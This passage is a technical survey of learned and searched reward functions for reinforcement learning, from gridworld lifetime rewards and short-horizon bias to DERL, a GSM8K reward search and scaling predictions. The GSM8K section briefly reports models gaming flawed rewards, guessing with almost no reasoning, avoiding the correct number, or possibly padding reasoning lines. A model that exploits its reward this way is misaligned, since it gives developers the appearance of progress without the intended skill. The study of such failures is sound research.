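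LIRPG's reward networks are about as large as its policy networks, so each update probably takes two or three times as much arithmetic as usual. Training with LIRPG still takes far less compute than the 80 training runs in a search by Ma and colleagues. But as with population-based training, the final reward may not suit a new agent.

### Learning a reward over whole lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, aimed to learn rewards that could train new agents. In their experiments, a lifetime starts with a random policy and lasts until the end of training, many episodes later. After each lifetime, the algorithm discards the policy, keeps the reward, and starts a new agent on a new version of the task. The objective is the extrinsic reward over the whole lifetime, as in Singh and colleagues' gridworld searches.

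One of their gridworlds, Random ABC, shows why the horizon matters. A room contains three objects, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one. Each object's value is drawn uniformly from a range and stays fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes. A's range is −1 to 1, B's is −0.5 to 0, and C's is 0 to 0.5.

On average A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, so an objective that covers one episode favours C. Always choosing C earns about 12.5 points in a lifetime. An agent that tries A once, then C once, and then always chooses the better of the two earns about 0.40 in each of the remaining 48 episodes, or roughly 19 points over its lifetime. Compared with always choosing C, this agent earns 0.25 points less in the first episode and about 0.15 more in every episode after the second.

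Agents trained with the learned reward explored in nearly this way. The policy can't carry information about the objects from one episode to the next, but the reward network takes the agent's whole history as input. It can reward a visit to A at first, then a visit to C, and then only visits to the better of the two.

The other gridworlds gave similar results:

- In Empty Rooms, the agent has to find an invisible goal that stays in place for the whole lifetime. The reward encouraged visits to new squares until the agent found the goal, then encouraged it to go straight back.
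- In Key-Box, the agent must pick up a key before it can open a box. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open one, while agents with the learned reward explored almost optimally.
- In a version of ABC where A and C swap values every 250 episodes, the reward turned negative shortly before the swap. This made the policy less fixed, and the agent adapted faster.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced the lifetime objective with a single-episode one, performance fell in both ABC worlds and in Key-Box. A single-episode objective penalises an episode spent finding out that A is bad, even if that knowledge leads to higher reward in later episodes.

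They also tested whether a reward would work for a different learner, which the gridworld papers of 2009 and 2010 had not done. A reward learned with actor-critic agents also helped agents that used Q-learning and agents that had extra actions. This result is encouraging for searches that use one learner to find a reward for another, but the test covered only small gridworlds and didn't show that the reward was the best one for the new learner.

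### The memory and compute for a longer horizon

Computing the exact gradient for a lifetime requires differentiating through every policy update in it. The intermediate results of each update have to be stored, so memory grows in proportion to the number of updates. In Key-Box, a lifetime can include about 31,000 updates. For a policy with a million four-byte weights, storing the weights alone after every update would take about 125 GB, compared with 20 MB for five updates. For a language model with 8 billion two-byte weights, even five copies would take 80 GB. Recomputing some results instead of storing them saves memory but takes more compute.

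Gradients over long horizons can also explode, vanish or become chaotic. And if the algorithm changes the reward only once per lifetime, it learns very slowly.

Zheng and colleagues therefore cut the gradient after five updates. A separate network, the lifetime value function, estimates the extrinsic reward that the agent will collect in the rest of its life:

> lifetime return ≈ rewards over the next n steps + γⁿ · estimated return after that

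The gradient still covers only five updates, but the objective includes an estimate of later rewards. Discounting makes the horizon shorter than the word "lifetime" suggests. With a γ of 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value, and a Key-Box lifetime can last 500,000 steps.

Learning the reward also took many lifetimes. The researchers ran 64 in parallel and made 200,000 updates to the reward, each after five short stretches of experience per lifetime. Multiplying these figures gives the number of steps:

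| Gridworld | Longest possible lifetime, steps | Steps to learn the reward | Equivalent lifetimes, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ABC | 500 | 256 million | 512,000 |
| ABC with swaps | 10,000 | 256 million | 25,600 |
| Empty Rooms | 20,000 | 512 million | 25,600 |
| Key-Box | 500,000 | 1.02 billion | 2,048 |

If a lifetime counts as a full run, the compute ratio is at least 2,000 and in one case over 500,000. Using the gradient removes the need to train a separate agent for each candidate reward, but learning a reward that can train new agents still requires a great many agents.

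### Why a short horizon favours small learning rates

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analyse the harm from looking only a few updates ahead. They study the learning rate, not the reward, because there they can calculate the best choice. Their model of training is a noisy quadratic:

> loss = ½ · Σ hᵢ · (θᵢ − cᵢ)²

Each θᵢ is one weight, and hᵢ is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises in that direction. The target cᵢ varies randomly around zero with variance σᵢ², much as the gradient in real training varies with the batch of data. The best value for every weight is zero.

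Let A be the average of θᵢ² for one weight. Without momentum, a step of gradient descent with learning rate α changes it to

> A ← (1 − αh)² · A + (αhσ)²

The first term is progress towards zero, and the second is noise that the step adds. With a single direction, the best learning rate is A / (h · (A + σ²)). This rate starts high and falls as the weight approaches zero, and always choosing the best rate for the next step also gives the best final result.

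Trouble starts when directions with different curvatures share one learning rate. Take a steep direction with h = 1 and a shallow one with h = 0.01, and let both have noise of variance 1. The weights start 1 and 10 away from zero, so each direction contributes 0.5 to the loss. The formula above gives the following losses for two fixed learning rates, leaving out the part of the loss that no weights can remove:

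| Measured after | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 300 steps | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 300 steps, then 50 with a falling rate | 0.27 | 0.03 |

After ten steps, the lower rate looks better because it adds less noise in the steep direction. But it hardly moves the weight in the shallow direction, where most of the remaining loss is. The higher rate does move that weight, and lowering the rate at the end removes most of the noise. A search that scores learning rates after ten steps would choose the lower rate, 0.1, and finish with about eight times the loss.

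Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. A schedule optimised for the final loss reduced it to 4.25, while one that chose the best learning rate and momentum for each next step reduced it to 63.86. The best fixed settings also beat the step-by-step schedule, at 42.19. Without noise, the step-by-step schedule matched the optimised one, so this form of the bias needs both noise and uneven curvature.

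They also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with learning-rate schedules tuned for horizons of 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with the schedule tuned for 100 steps as with the one tuned for 20,000. Classification errors differed much less. Removing the noise from the look-ahead didn't fix the problem, because the algorithm then chose learning rates so large that training became unstable.

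### How much of this applies to rewards

Part of the argument applies directly to learned rewards, because in a plain policy-gradient method, doubling every reward doubles the size of each update, just as doubling the learning rate would. A reward network can therefore act as a learning-rate schedule, and an algorithm that evaluates it over a few noisy updates may shrink the rewards too soon. The effect is weaker with learners that rescale their gradients or rewards.

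The rest of the comparison with reward search is only an analogy. The quadratic model has no actions or exploration, so it can't predict whether a bonus for touching a cup will help or hurt after a million steps. The thousandfold difference in training loss also doesn't indicate how much a reward search would lose by looking only a few updates ahead.

The conditions under which the bias disappears in the quadratic model also don't carry over to learned rewards. In Random ABC, a one-episode objective favours C on average even with noise-free gradients. The lifetime experiments are therefore better evidence about rewards than the quadratic model, although they are much smaller than most uses of reward search. Greedy selection in populations and early stopping of separate candidates carry a similar risk.

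### Bootstrapped targets

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, extend the horizon without lengthening the gradient. Their method adjusts whatever controls the learner's updates, which could include a reward:

1. The agent makes K updates, and the algorithm keeps a record of them for the gradient.
2. The agent makes L more updates without such a record. The last of these follows the task's own objective.
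3. The algorithm treats the resulting policy as a fixed target.
4. It changes the settings so that the first K updates would have ended closer to that target.

If K is 5 and L is 20, the agent learns to get roughly as far in five updates as it otherwise would in 25. The 20 extra updates take compute, but computing the gradient takes memory only for the first five. Flennerhag and colleagues report the best Atari result at the time among agents that learn without a model of the game.

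The remedy is limited because the target comes mostly from the current settings. If the current reward leads the agent into a dead end, the extra updates take it further in, and only the last one moves it towards the task. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) accordingly describes the method as reducing short-sightedness without removing it. *Optimistic Meta-Gradients* (2023) adds that the method can diverge if the gradient in the target has the wrong scale.

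### Unbiased estimates from short stretches

Another remedy is to use evolution strategies, which avoid computing gradients through the learner's updates. They make small random changes to the settings, train a copy of the learner with each change, and move the settings towards the changes that worked best. If the copies train only briefly, the method still has the usual short-horizon bias.

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, correct this by letting each copy continue from where it stopped. Each copy gets a new random change for every stretch of training, and the algorithm also keeps a running total of its past changes:

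> estimate = 1/(N · σ²) · Σ (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ) · Lₖ

The sum is over N copies. For each copy, ε₁ to εₖ are its random changes so far, σ² is their variance, and Lₖ is its score in the latest stretch. A change made in the first stretch still gets credit if it improves the score in the twentieth. Changes with no effect on the score cancel out on average.

Memory use does not grow with the length of the run, and the score can be anything a program can measure, including a success rate. But the running total grows with each stretch, which can make the estimates noisier. The settings also change during the run, so each copy's state partly reflects old settings. The algorithm has to change the settings slowly to keep this error small.

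The copies must also train to the end before late effects can appear. The method lets the algorithm improve the settings many times during a run, but it doesn't shorten the run. Vicol and colleagues used it to tune learning rates and to train learned optimisers and a control policy, but they didn't test it on reward search.

### Hundreds of agents to learn one update rule

The largest recent project to use gradients through updates learned an update rule rather than a reward. *disco rl*, the project page for the *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a neural network that replaces the hand-written loss function. The network takes in the agent's predictions and the reward written by the environment's designers, and determines how the agent's weights should change.

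Hundreds of agents trained in parallel, each in its own environment, using one shared update rule. Gradients through the agents' updates then improved the rule. The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games and also worked on two other sets of environments. Disco103 added those environments to the training set, and the researchers tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report matching or beating the best existing algorithms on a number of benchmarks.

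The project page doesn't give the total number of chips or hours used. Training hundreds of agents, even once each, would take hundreds of times the compute of training one. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that experiments in meta-learning, the wider field of learning how to learn, can take thousands of TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks).

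To make the gradients manageable, the team used a method from *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025). Compared with standard implementations, the method reduces memory use more than tenfold, but running time by at most 25%. A designer could use the spare memory for a longer horizon, but would still have to train the agents.

The rule also trained agents that had many more weights and much more data than the agents used to find it. One search could therefore serve many later agents, spreading its compute across them, as Alet and colleagues argue for general rewards.

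## Reward search for small language models: DERL and a GSM8K search

Computing gradients through a learner's updates takes so much memory that it is hard to do with language models. In *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) instead treat each training run as a black box that returns a score. Their method, DERL, trains a small language model to propose rewards that lead to high scores. This model has 0.5 billion parameters, and the models trained on its rewards have 1.5 or 3 billion. They published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

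### A reward built from four scores

The proposer can only write a formula that combines four scores, each from a short hand-written function. In ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks that the model carries out through text, the first score, g₁, is 1 if the model completes the task and 0 otherwise. The other three are the average reward per step in the first, middle and last third of the attempt.

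The paper's example is an attempt of six steps that earn 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so g₂ is 0.5, g₃ is 1 and g₄ is 0. If that attempt succeeds, one of the formulas that the proposer wrote early in its training gives

> reward = g₁ + g₂ · g₃/2 − g₄/3 = 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25

If the attempt fails, the same six steps still earn 0.25, so the model can learn something from a good start. The formula also deducts points for good steps in the last third, which a person would be unlikely to do.

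For mathematics, the four scores check whether the final answer is correct, whether it is in the required box, whether the text contains phrases like "step 1", and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text.

The inner runs use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares them:

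> advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. Adding a constant to the reward, or doubling it, leaves every advantage unchanged, so many formulas that look different train the model in exactly the same way, and the space of useful formulas is much smaller than it looks. For example, the proposer wrote g₁ + 0.5 · (g₂ + 0.5 · (g₃ + 0.5 · (g₄ + 0.5))), which gives the four scores weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 and adds a constant that has no effect.

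### What the proposer learns

In each round, the proposer writes eight formulas, and a separate inner run trains a model on each one. A formula's validation score is its model's success rate on tasks held back from training, or zero if the formula cannot run. GRPO then updates the proposer, this time with the eight validation scores as rewards, so that it becomes more likely to write formulas like the higher-scoring ones.

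Despite the method's name, no gradient passes through the inner runs. The update follows

> gradient = E[ v(φ) · ∇ log π(φ) ]

where π(φ) is the probability that the proposer writes formula φ, and v(φ) is the resulting validation score. The revised paper says explicitly that inner training is a black box. DERL therefore avoids the short look-ahead of methods like LIRPG, but it needs an inner run for every score.

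Cheng and colleagues print the formulas and scores from four rounds on ALFWorld. About half the formulas in the first two rounds scored close to zero, several because of an extra closing bracket, but none did by the fourth round. The best score hardly changed, from 0.8945 in the first round to 0.8984 in the fourth. That difference is smaller than the noise, since the same formula, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, scored 0.8848 in one run and 0.875 in another.

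So in these rounds the proposer mainly learned to avoid useless formulas. This raises the average score, which is what the paper's training curves show, but the designer uses only the best reward. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) trained a language model to suggest improvements to GRPO training code, tested 256 suggestions at a time, and likewise found that the average score rose but the maximum did not. If this pattern is typical, a designer could stop after the first round or two and lose little, or skip training the proposer and write a filter for broken formulas instead.

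### Restarting each run or continuing from the best

The revised paper describes two versions of DERL. DERL-base starts every inner run from the same initial model, so differences in score come from the reward and from random variation. It needs 40 to 128 inner runs, depending on the benchmark. DERL-full starts each round from the best model of the previous round, much like population-based training, and its inner runs are shorter.

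For ALFWorld, where the final run lasts 100 epochs, the costs are:

| | DERL-base | DERL-full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner runs | 128 | 80 |
| Epochs per inner run | 40 | 10 |
| Total epochs | 5,120 | 800 |
| Equivalent full runs | 51 | 8 |
| Adjusted for less data per epoch | 41 | 6.4 |
| With one final full run | 42 | 7.4 |

The adjustment is needed because inner runs train on only 80% of the data, which makes an inner epoch shorter than an epoch of the final run. The other 20% is used for validation tasks.

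DERL-full uses about as much compute as eight full runs, because it trains eight models in each round and its ten rounds of 10 epochs add up to the length of one full run. The rounds also add up to about one full run on the other benchmarks. In mathematics, for example, seven rounds of two epochs make 14 epochs, compared with 15 for a full run. DERL-base needs about 64 runs of 10 epochs in mathematics, equivalent to about 43 full runs before the adjustment for data.

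Epoch counts are an imperfect measure of compute because a reward can lead a language model to write longer answers, which take longer to generate. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues stop any inner run that exceeds about 1.3 times the FLOP of training on correctness alone, or 3.5 hours, and score the model as it stands. With eight runs in parallel, the eight rounds of DERL-base take at most 28 hours of training. The cap keeps compute predictable, but it cuts short training with any reward that works by encouraging longer reasoning.

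### Large gains in ALFWorld, small ones in mathematics

Cheng and colleagues tested ALFWorld models at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest, the model trains on four types of task and the test uses two others:

| Reward | Familiar tasks | New variants of familiar types | New types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success only | 76.6% | 71.1% | 29.7% |
| Average of the four scores | 88.1% | 85.4% | 30.5% |
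| RLVMR, a published hand-designed reward | 89.1% | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| DERL-base | 91.0% | 89.1% | 65.0% |
| DERL-full | 91.8% | 88.3% | 76.4% |

On familiar types, a plain average of the four scores gives most of the gain, and the search adds about three or four percentage points. On new types, DERL-base more than doubles the success rate of the plain average, although both rewards use the same four scores. The improvement over RLVMR is smaller, about 9 points for DERL-base and 20 for DERL-full.

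The search helps most on new types of task, which is odd because its validation tasks come from the training data and it never measures success on new types. In the printed rounds, most formulas that worked at all scored between 0.82 and 0.90, so validation gave little basis for choosing among them. Some of them might do much better or much worse than the winner on new types, so a designer who cares about new types should hold back one type of task for validation.

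DERL-full's lead over DERL-base might not come from better rewards either. DERL-full keeps the best of eight trained models in every round, which could improve its results even if all eight had the same reward.

In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks together, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems):

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
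| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer only | 82.6% | 58.8% |
| Correct answer and format | 86.4% | 55.9% |
| Average of the four scores | 86.5% | 55.8% |
| DERL-base | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| DERL-full | 87.6% | 60.2% |

Each simple reward does well on one benchmark and worse on the other, while DERL does well on both. But DERL beats the best simple reward on each benchmark by only about 1 point. An accuracy near 87% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so DERL's lead there could be chance. When the model trained on MATH alone, DERL-base scored 83.2% on GSM8K, slightly below the 83.9% from rewarding correctness and format.

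### What the simple rewards would gain from the same compute

The two GRPO baselines for ALFWorld, success only and the plain average, were each trained once for 150 steps, 50% longer than DERL's final run. Including the search, DERL-base used about 28 times as much compute as a baseline, and DERL-full used about five times as much as a baseline. The results tables therefore compare the result of a whole search with the result of a single run.

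Training the baselines for longer would probably not close the gap on new task types. The plain average already reaches 85% on new variants of familiar types, and more practice on those may do little for new ones. Longer training compares better with reward search when the task resembles the training data, and in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* it beat a reward search on the one-legged hopper.

DERL-full needs a different control. One could train eight copies of the model on the plain average and, after every 10 epochs, replace them all with copies of the best one. This would use the same compute as DERL-full and select among models in the same way, so any remaining difference would come from the changing rewards.

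The revised paper compares the trained proposer with random search and a prompted GPT-4o on GSM8K, giving each the same budget to propose formulas. This is the right way to test whether training the proposer is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether searching is, because all three methods search. GSM8K also leaves little room for a difference, since the rewards in the table above span only 5 points.

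A preliminary experiment in the paper suggests that a method using much less compute can do as well in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues took answers that a model had already written and fitted a formula with 12 adjustable weights to output close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. They then trained the 3-billion-parameter model once on the fitted reward. It scored 85.5% on GSM8K and 62.9% on MATH, and the MATH score was higher than that of either version of DERL. Fitting the formula required no inner runs, so the procedure used little more compute than one full run. The differences are too small to prove that the fitted reward is better, but the result makes 40 full runs hard to justify for this task.

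### Fifty rewards for GSM8K on one GPU

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, by Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, describes the search that took about 40 hours on a single GPU. The search follows Eureka more closely than DERL does. A large language model, Kimi K2, writes ten reward programs per round for five rounds, and before each new round it receives a ranking of all earlier rewards by score.

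The inner runs train Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta. To keep each run short, the search stores the model's weights in 4 bits each, trains only a LoRA adapter with about 83 million weights, and stops after 500 steps. With a batch size of four, a run uses at most 2,000 of the 7,473 training questions.

The search adds each new reward to three fixed rewards, which check the answer and the format. The fixed rewards stay on because a plausible reward can ruin training when used alone. Even with them, three of the 50 new rewards did serious damage. One gave a large bonus for correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning. The model learned to guess with almost no reasoning, and got 1,270 of 1,319 questions wrong. Another deducted a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to stop the model from copying it. The model learned to avoid the correct number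 in its reasoning.

The highest-scoring reward only counts non-blank lines of reasoning and is largest for three or more. A model could exploit this by padding its reasoning, but Ahmadi and colleagues found little sign of it. Correct answers averaged 6.5 lines and wrong ones 5.5, and lines in correct answers were more likely to contain arithmetic.

After the search, they trained the model on sums of several winning rewards. In the table, strict accuracy requires the answer in the right tags, while lenient accuracy also accepts a number elsewhere in the text:

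| Rewards added to the fixed three | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.8% | not reported |
| Best single reward | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Best three | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Best five | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Five, one from each round | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Five at random | 2.4% | not reported |

The paper ranks rewards by F1, which it describes as a balance between correctness and format, but this gives the same order as ranking by strict accuracy. The paper counts every question as right, wrong or unreadable, and with those definitions F1 equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is strict accuracy, so F1 increases with a.

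Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates on the test set, which they also used for the final results, so the winners' scores are somewhat too high. That can explain only a small part of the improvement of about 22 points over the fixed rewards. Even if all 50 rewards were equally good, the luckiest would beat the average by at most about 3 points because of which questions were in the test set. Ahmadi and colleagues also retrained the best combination with two more seeds, and it scored 65.2% and 62.7%.

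Formatting is a more serious concern. The model trained with the best three rewards gains 9 points under lenient scoring, which brings it level with the models trained with larger combinations. It could therefore solve the problems but often put the answer in the wrong place. The model trained on the fixed rewards alone may have the same fault, and without its lenient score we can't tell how much of the 22-point difference comes from better arithmetic. The study also compares its result with several untrained models of similar size, but not with untrained Llama-3.2-3B.

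The short runs may favour rewards that teach the format quickly. A combination of five rewards reached 59.1% after 300 steps, while combinations of five trained for 500 steps reached about 65%, so models were probably still improving when the runs ended. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that 500 steps are too few to identify rewards that help only later, and suggest retraining with the best rewards for 2,000 steps. Five such runs would take as much compute as training 20 candidates for 500 steps.

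They conclude from the random combination's 2.4% that feedback between rounds drives the gain. That draw included the reward for short reasoning, the worst of the 50. About 72% of random draws would have included none of the three harmful rewards, and their results might look quite different. The average candidate improved over the rounds, from an F1 of 0.596 to 0.632, but the F1 with no added reward was already 0.609. Measuring the value of feedback would require comparing the search with 50 rewards written in a single round.

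Each of the 50 inner runs was as long as a final run. Including the seven combinations, the search used about 57 full runs, slightly more than DERL-base did on ALFWorld.

### The largest models in an inner loop

Neither search trained a model with more than about 3 billion parameters. Other searches from 2026 change other parts of language-model training, but not the reward. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) starts from GRPO and evaluates 64 variants of the learning algorithm on mathematics. This approach would also suit rewards and, like the reward searches, it requires a training run for every variant.

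*From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that multiplication by training only one model at a time. A 4-billion-parameter model learns to plan paths for several agents on a grid. After each stage, it reads a summary of its own failures and chooses the mix of maps for the next stage. The whole process takes little more compute than one long run. The final model found valid paths for three agents in 52% of cases, compared with 40% after training on a random mix. The same scheme could adjust reward weights between stages, but it would try only one candidate per stage, so it wouldn't show whether another would have worked better.

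*LLMZero* (2026) uses language-model agents to search for training strategies, and its inner runs train models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Eight billion is the largest size found so far in the inner loop of a published search of this kind, though laboratories may have trained larger models in unpublished searches. These runs also update only LoRA adapters, and each dataset has only 5,000 training examples. To save compute, an agent checks the training curves every 15 minutes and stops a run if it judges that the run has no realistic chance of beating the best score so far.

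## Whether reward choices made in small runs hold in large ones

So far, a reward for a language model with far more than 8 billion parameters would have to come from a search on a smaller model, probably with less training.

Rank agreement measures how well reward choices made in small proxy runs hold in full runs by comparing the order of the candidates in each. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

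A high correlation between reward rankings in small and large runs can be misleading. Three of the 50 rewards in Ahmadi and colleagues' GSM8K search did serious damage, and they would probably rank near the bottom at most model sizes. Consistently low rankings for such rewards raise the correlation, but the designer needs small runs that can pick out the best of the good rewards.

### The nearest direct tests

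A direct test would train policies on several rewards at more than one scale, with more than one seed. Eight rewards, two scales and three seeds would take 48 runs, half of them at the larger scale. No one appears to have published such a test with frontier models. The closest published tests compare training choices other than the reward, in much smaller models.

In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tuned learning settings on a small model and used them for a larger one from the same family. They compared five settings on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90, which means they differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Two random orders would agree at least this well about once in 24 tries, so the result is encouraging but weak. High learning rates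 did not transfer.

With the same time budget, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on GSM8K with settings found on the small model, and 86.9% with settings found by training the large model itself. The difference is small enough to be chance, but searching on the small model at least did not lower accuracy.

Small and large runs agreed less on choices of pretraining data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, reports Spearman correlations below 0.75 between small and large models at standard learning rates. Training the small models with very low learning rates improved the agreement. Researchers could try similar changes to the proxy runs in a reward search, but a very low learning rate might change the policy too little for it to be scored.

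### Predicting a longer run from its beginning

The strongest evidence for prediction concerns training length. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing whether the first part of a run predicts the rest. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Every 100 updates, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from training. They then fitted a curve to the results:

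> R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A choice that raises A gives a better result after long training, while one that changes only B or C_mid affects how quickly the run approaches the same ceiling.

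The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, Khatri and colleagues predicted results up to 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. These predictions extend compute by factors of 2 and 2.8, far less than a search for a frontier run would need.

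The prediction also depends on the type of curve fitted. When fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted that the 8-billion-parameter model would eventually solve every problem.

Khatri and colleagues exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their curve fits because training follows a different pattern during that period. For most runs, that is about one pass through the training problems. Each of Ahmadi and colleagues' inner runs used at most 27% of its training questions, so it would have ended before the fitted period begins.

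### When the early leader loses

Batch size, the number of attempts per update, shows how an early ranking can reverse. The table uses Khatri and colleagues' fitted values for two batch sizes and assumes that both runs start with a pass rate of 0.3:

| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

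The larger batch takes the lead only after about 38,000 GPU-hours, so anyone who compared the two pass rates at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batch, which ends up worse. Comparing fitted ceilings can avoid this mistake, but only once the slower run, which uses the larger batch, has gone far enough to show where it will level off. That run needs about 10,900 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

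A reward search could use the same method and rank candidates by their predicted final scores. Khatri and colleagues tested few choices that concern the reward, however. The clearest was a penalty on long answers, which they added to the reward for correct ones:

> penalty = (14,000 − length) / 2,000 − 1, limited to values between −1 and 0

The length penalty is zero up to 12,000 tokens and reaches −1 at 14,000. The standard recipe instead interrupts the model and asks for its final answer. After 16,000 GPU-hours, the penalty had done no better than the interruptions. Three ways of rescaling rewards before each update also gave similar results.

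In this last set of comparisons, each run changed one part of the recipe. The ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other, the same as the margin of error Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs. Even with 16,000 GPU-hours per variant, they could reliably rank the variants only by speed, not by ceiling. If several good rewards differ by as little, small runs will not find the best one, but choosing another of them would lower the ceiling only slightly.

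They did not compare different rewards for solving the problem, and left rewards for intermediate steps to future work. Their results therefore show that progress under one simple reward can be predictable, but not that the curves for 80 different rewards would be.

### Disagreement about the ceiling

Later studies find that similar curves describe most training runs well, but they disagree about how much the curves predict. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fitted curves to, on average, the first 71% of each run and checked them against the rest. The method suited most runs but not unstable ones. Khatri and colleagues had the same problem with their early baseline, which broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Their formula has no term for a breakdown, but they found that a rising share of cut-off answers was a reliable warning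 sign.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from a short run because several curves can fit the same points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a curve with a ceiling and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted well, and the better predictor of later results varied between runs and benchmarks. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably until a run is long enough to level off, and stopping a run that late saves little compute.

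A search only needs to rank the candidates correctly, so an error that affects all the predictions equally does no harm. But the rewards under which agents learn slowly have the least complete learning curves, which makes it hardest to predict where their performance will level off. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that its fitted curves stayed stable without the last 30% of the data, but it recommends them as an additional measure, not a substitute for long runs.

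### Moving to a larger model

A larger model is a different learner, and the gridworld experiments showed that the best reward can depend on the learner. Khatri and colleagues' curves had the same general shape for Scout as for the smaller model, but two of their other choices had different effects:

- Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision made little difference to the final recipe with 8 billion parameters, but improved results for Scout.
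- Training with a loss function called GSPO sometimes collapsed. Restarting from an earlier copy rescued the smaller model but not Scout.

Tests on the smaller model alone could have led a designer to leave out the precision fix or to keep the unstable loss.

Which reward works best may depend on model size. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. The usual reward in this field, which gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, did worse than two rewards with partial credit under all three seeds, even when the trained models were scored by exact matches.

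The paper suggests, but doesn't establish, that the problem is too little variation among the rewards that GRPO compares. If every attempt at a question gets zero, GRPO learns nothing from it. A larger model would find more exact answers and so need partial credit less, so a search with a small model could overvalue it. The experiment included no larger model, so it doesn't show whether the rewards would rank differently with one.

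Poor tuning can also distort comparisons between model sizes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters if each experiment is rigorously tuned, but advises care in extrapolating. In a reward search, tuning the learning rate separately for every candidate would multiply the number of runs.

### Random rewards and the choice of model family

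Two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five rewards, some of them deliberately useless. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| What earned the reward | Gain, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
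| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with a random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The same rewards mostly failed on other model families. OLMo2-7B showed a clear gain only from rewarding correct answers, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with informative rewards.

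The difference seems to come from behaviors the models learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 61% with code and 28% without. After training on the random reward, it used code in about 95% of its answers. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate with code (40%) than without it (62%).

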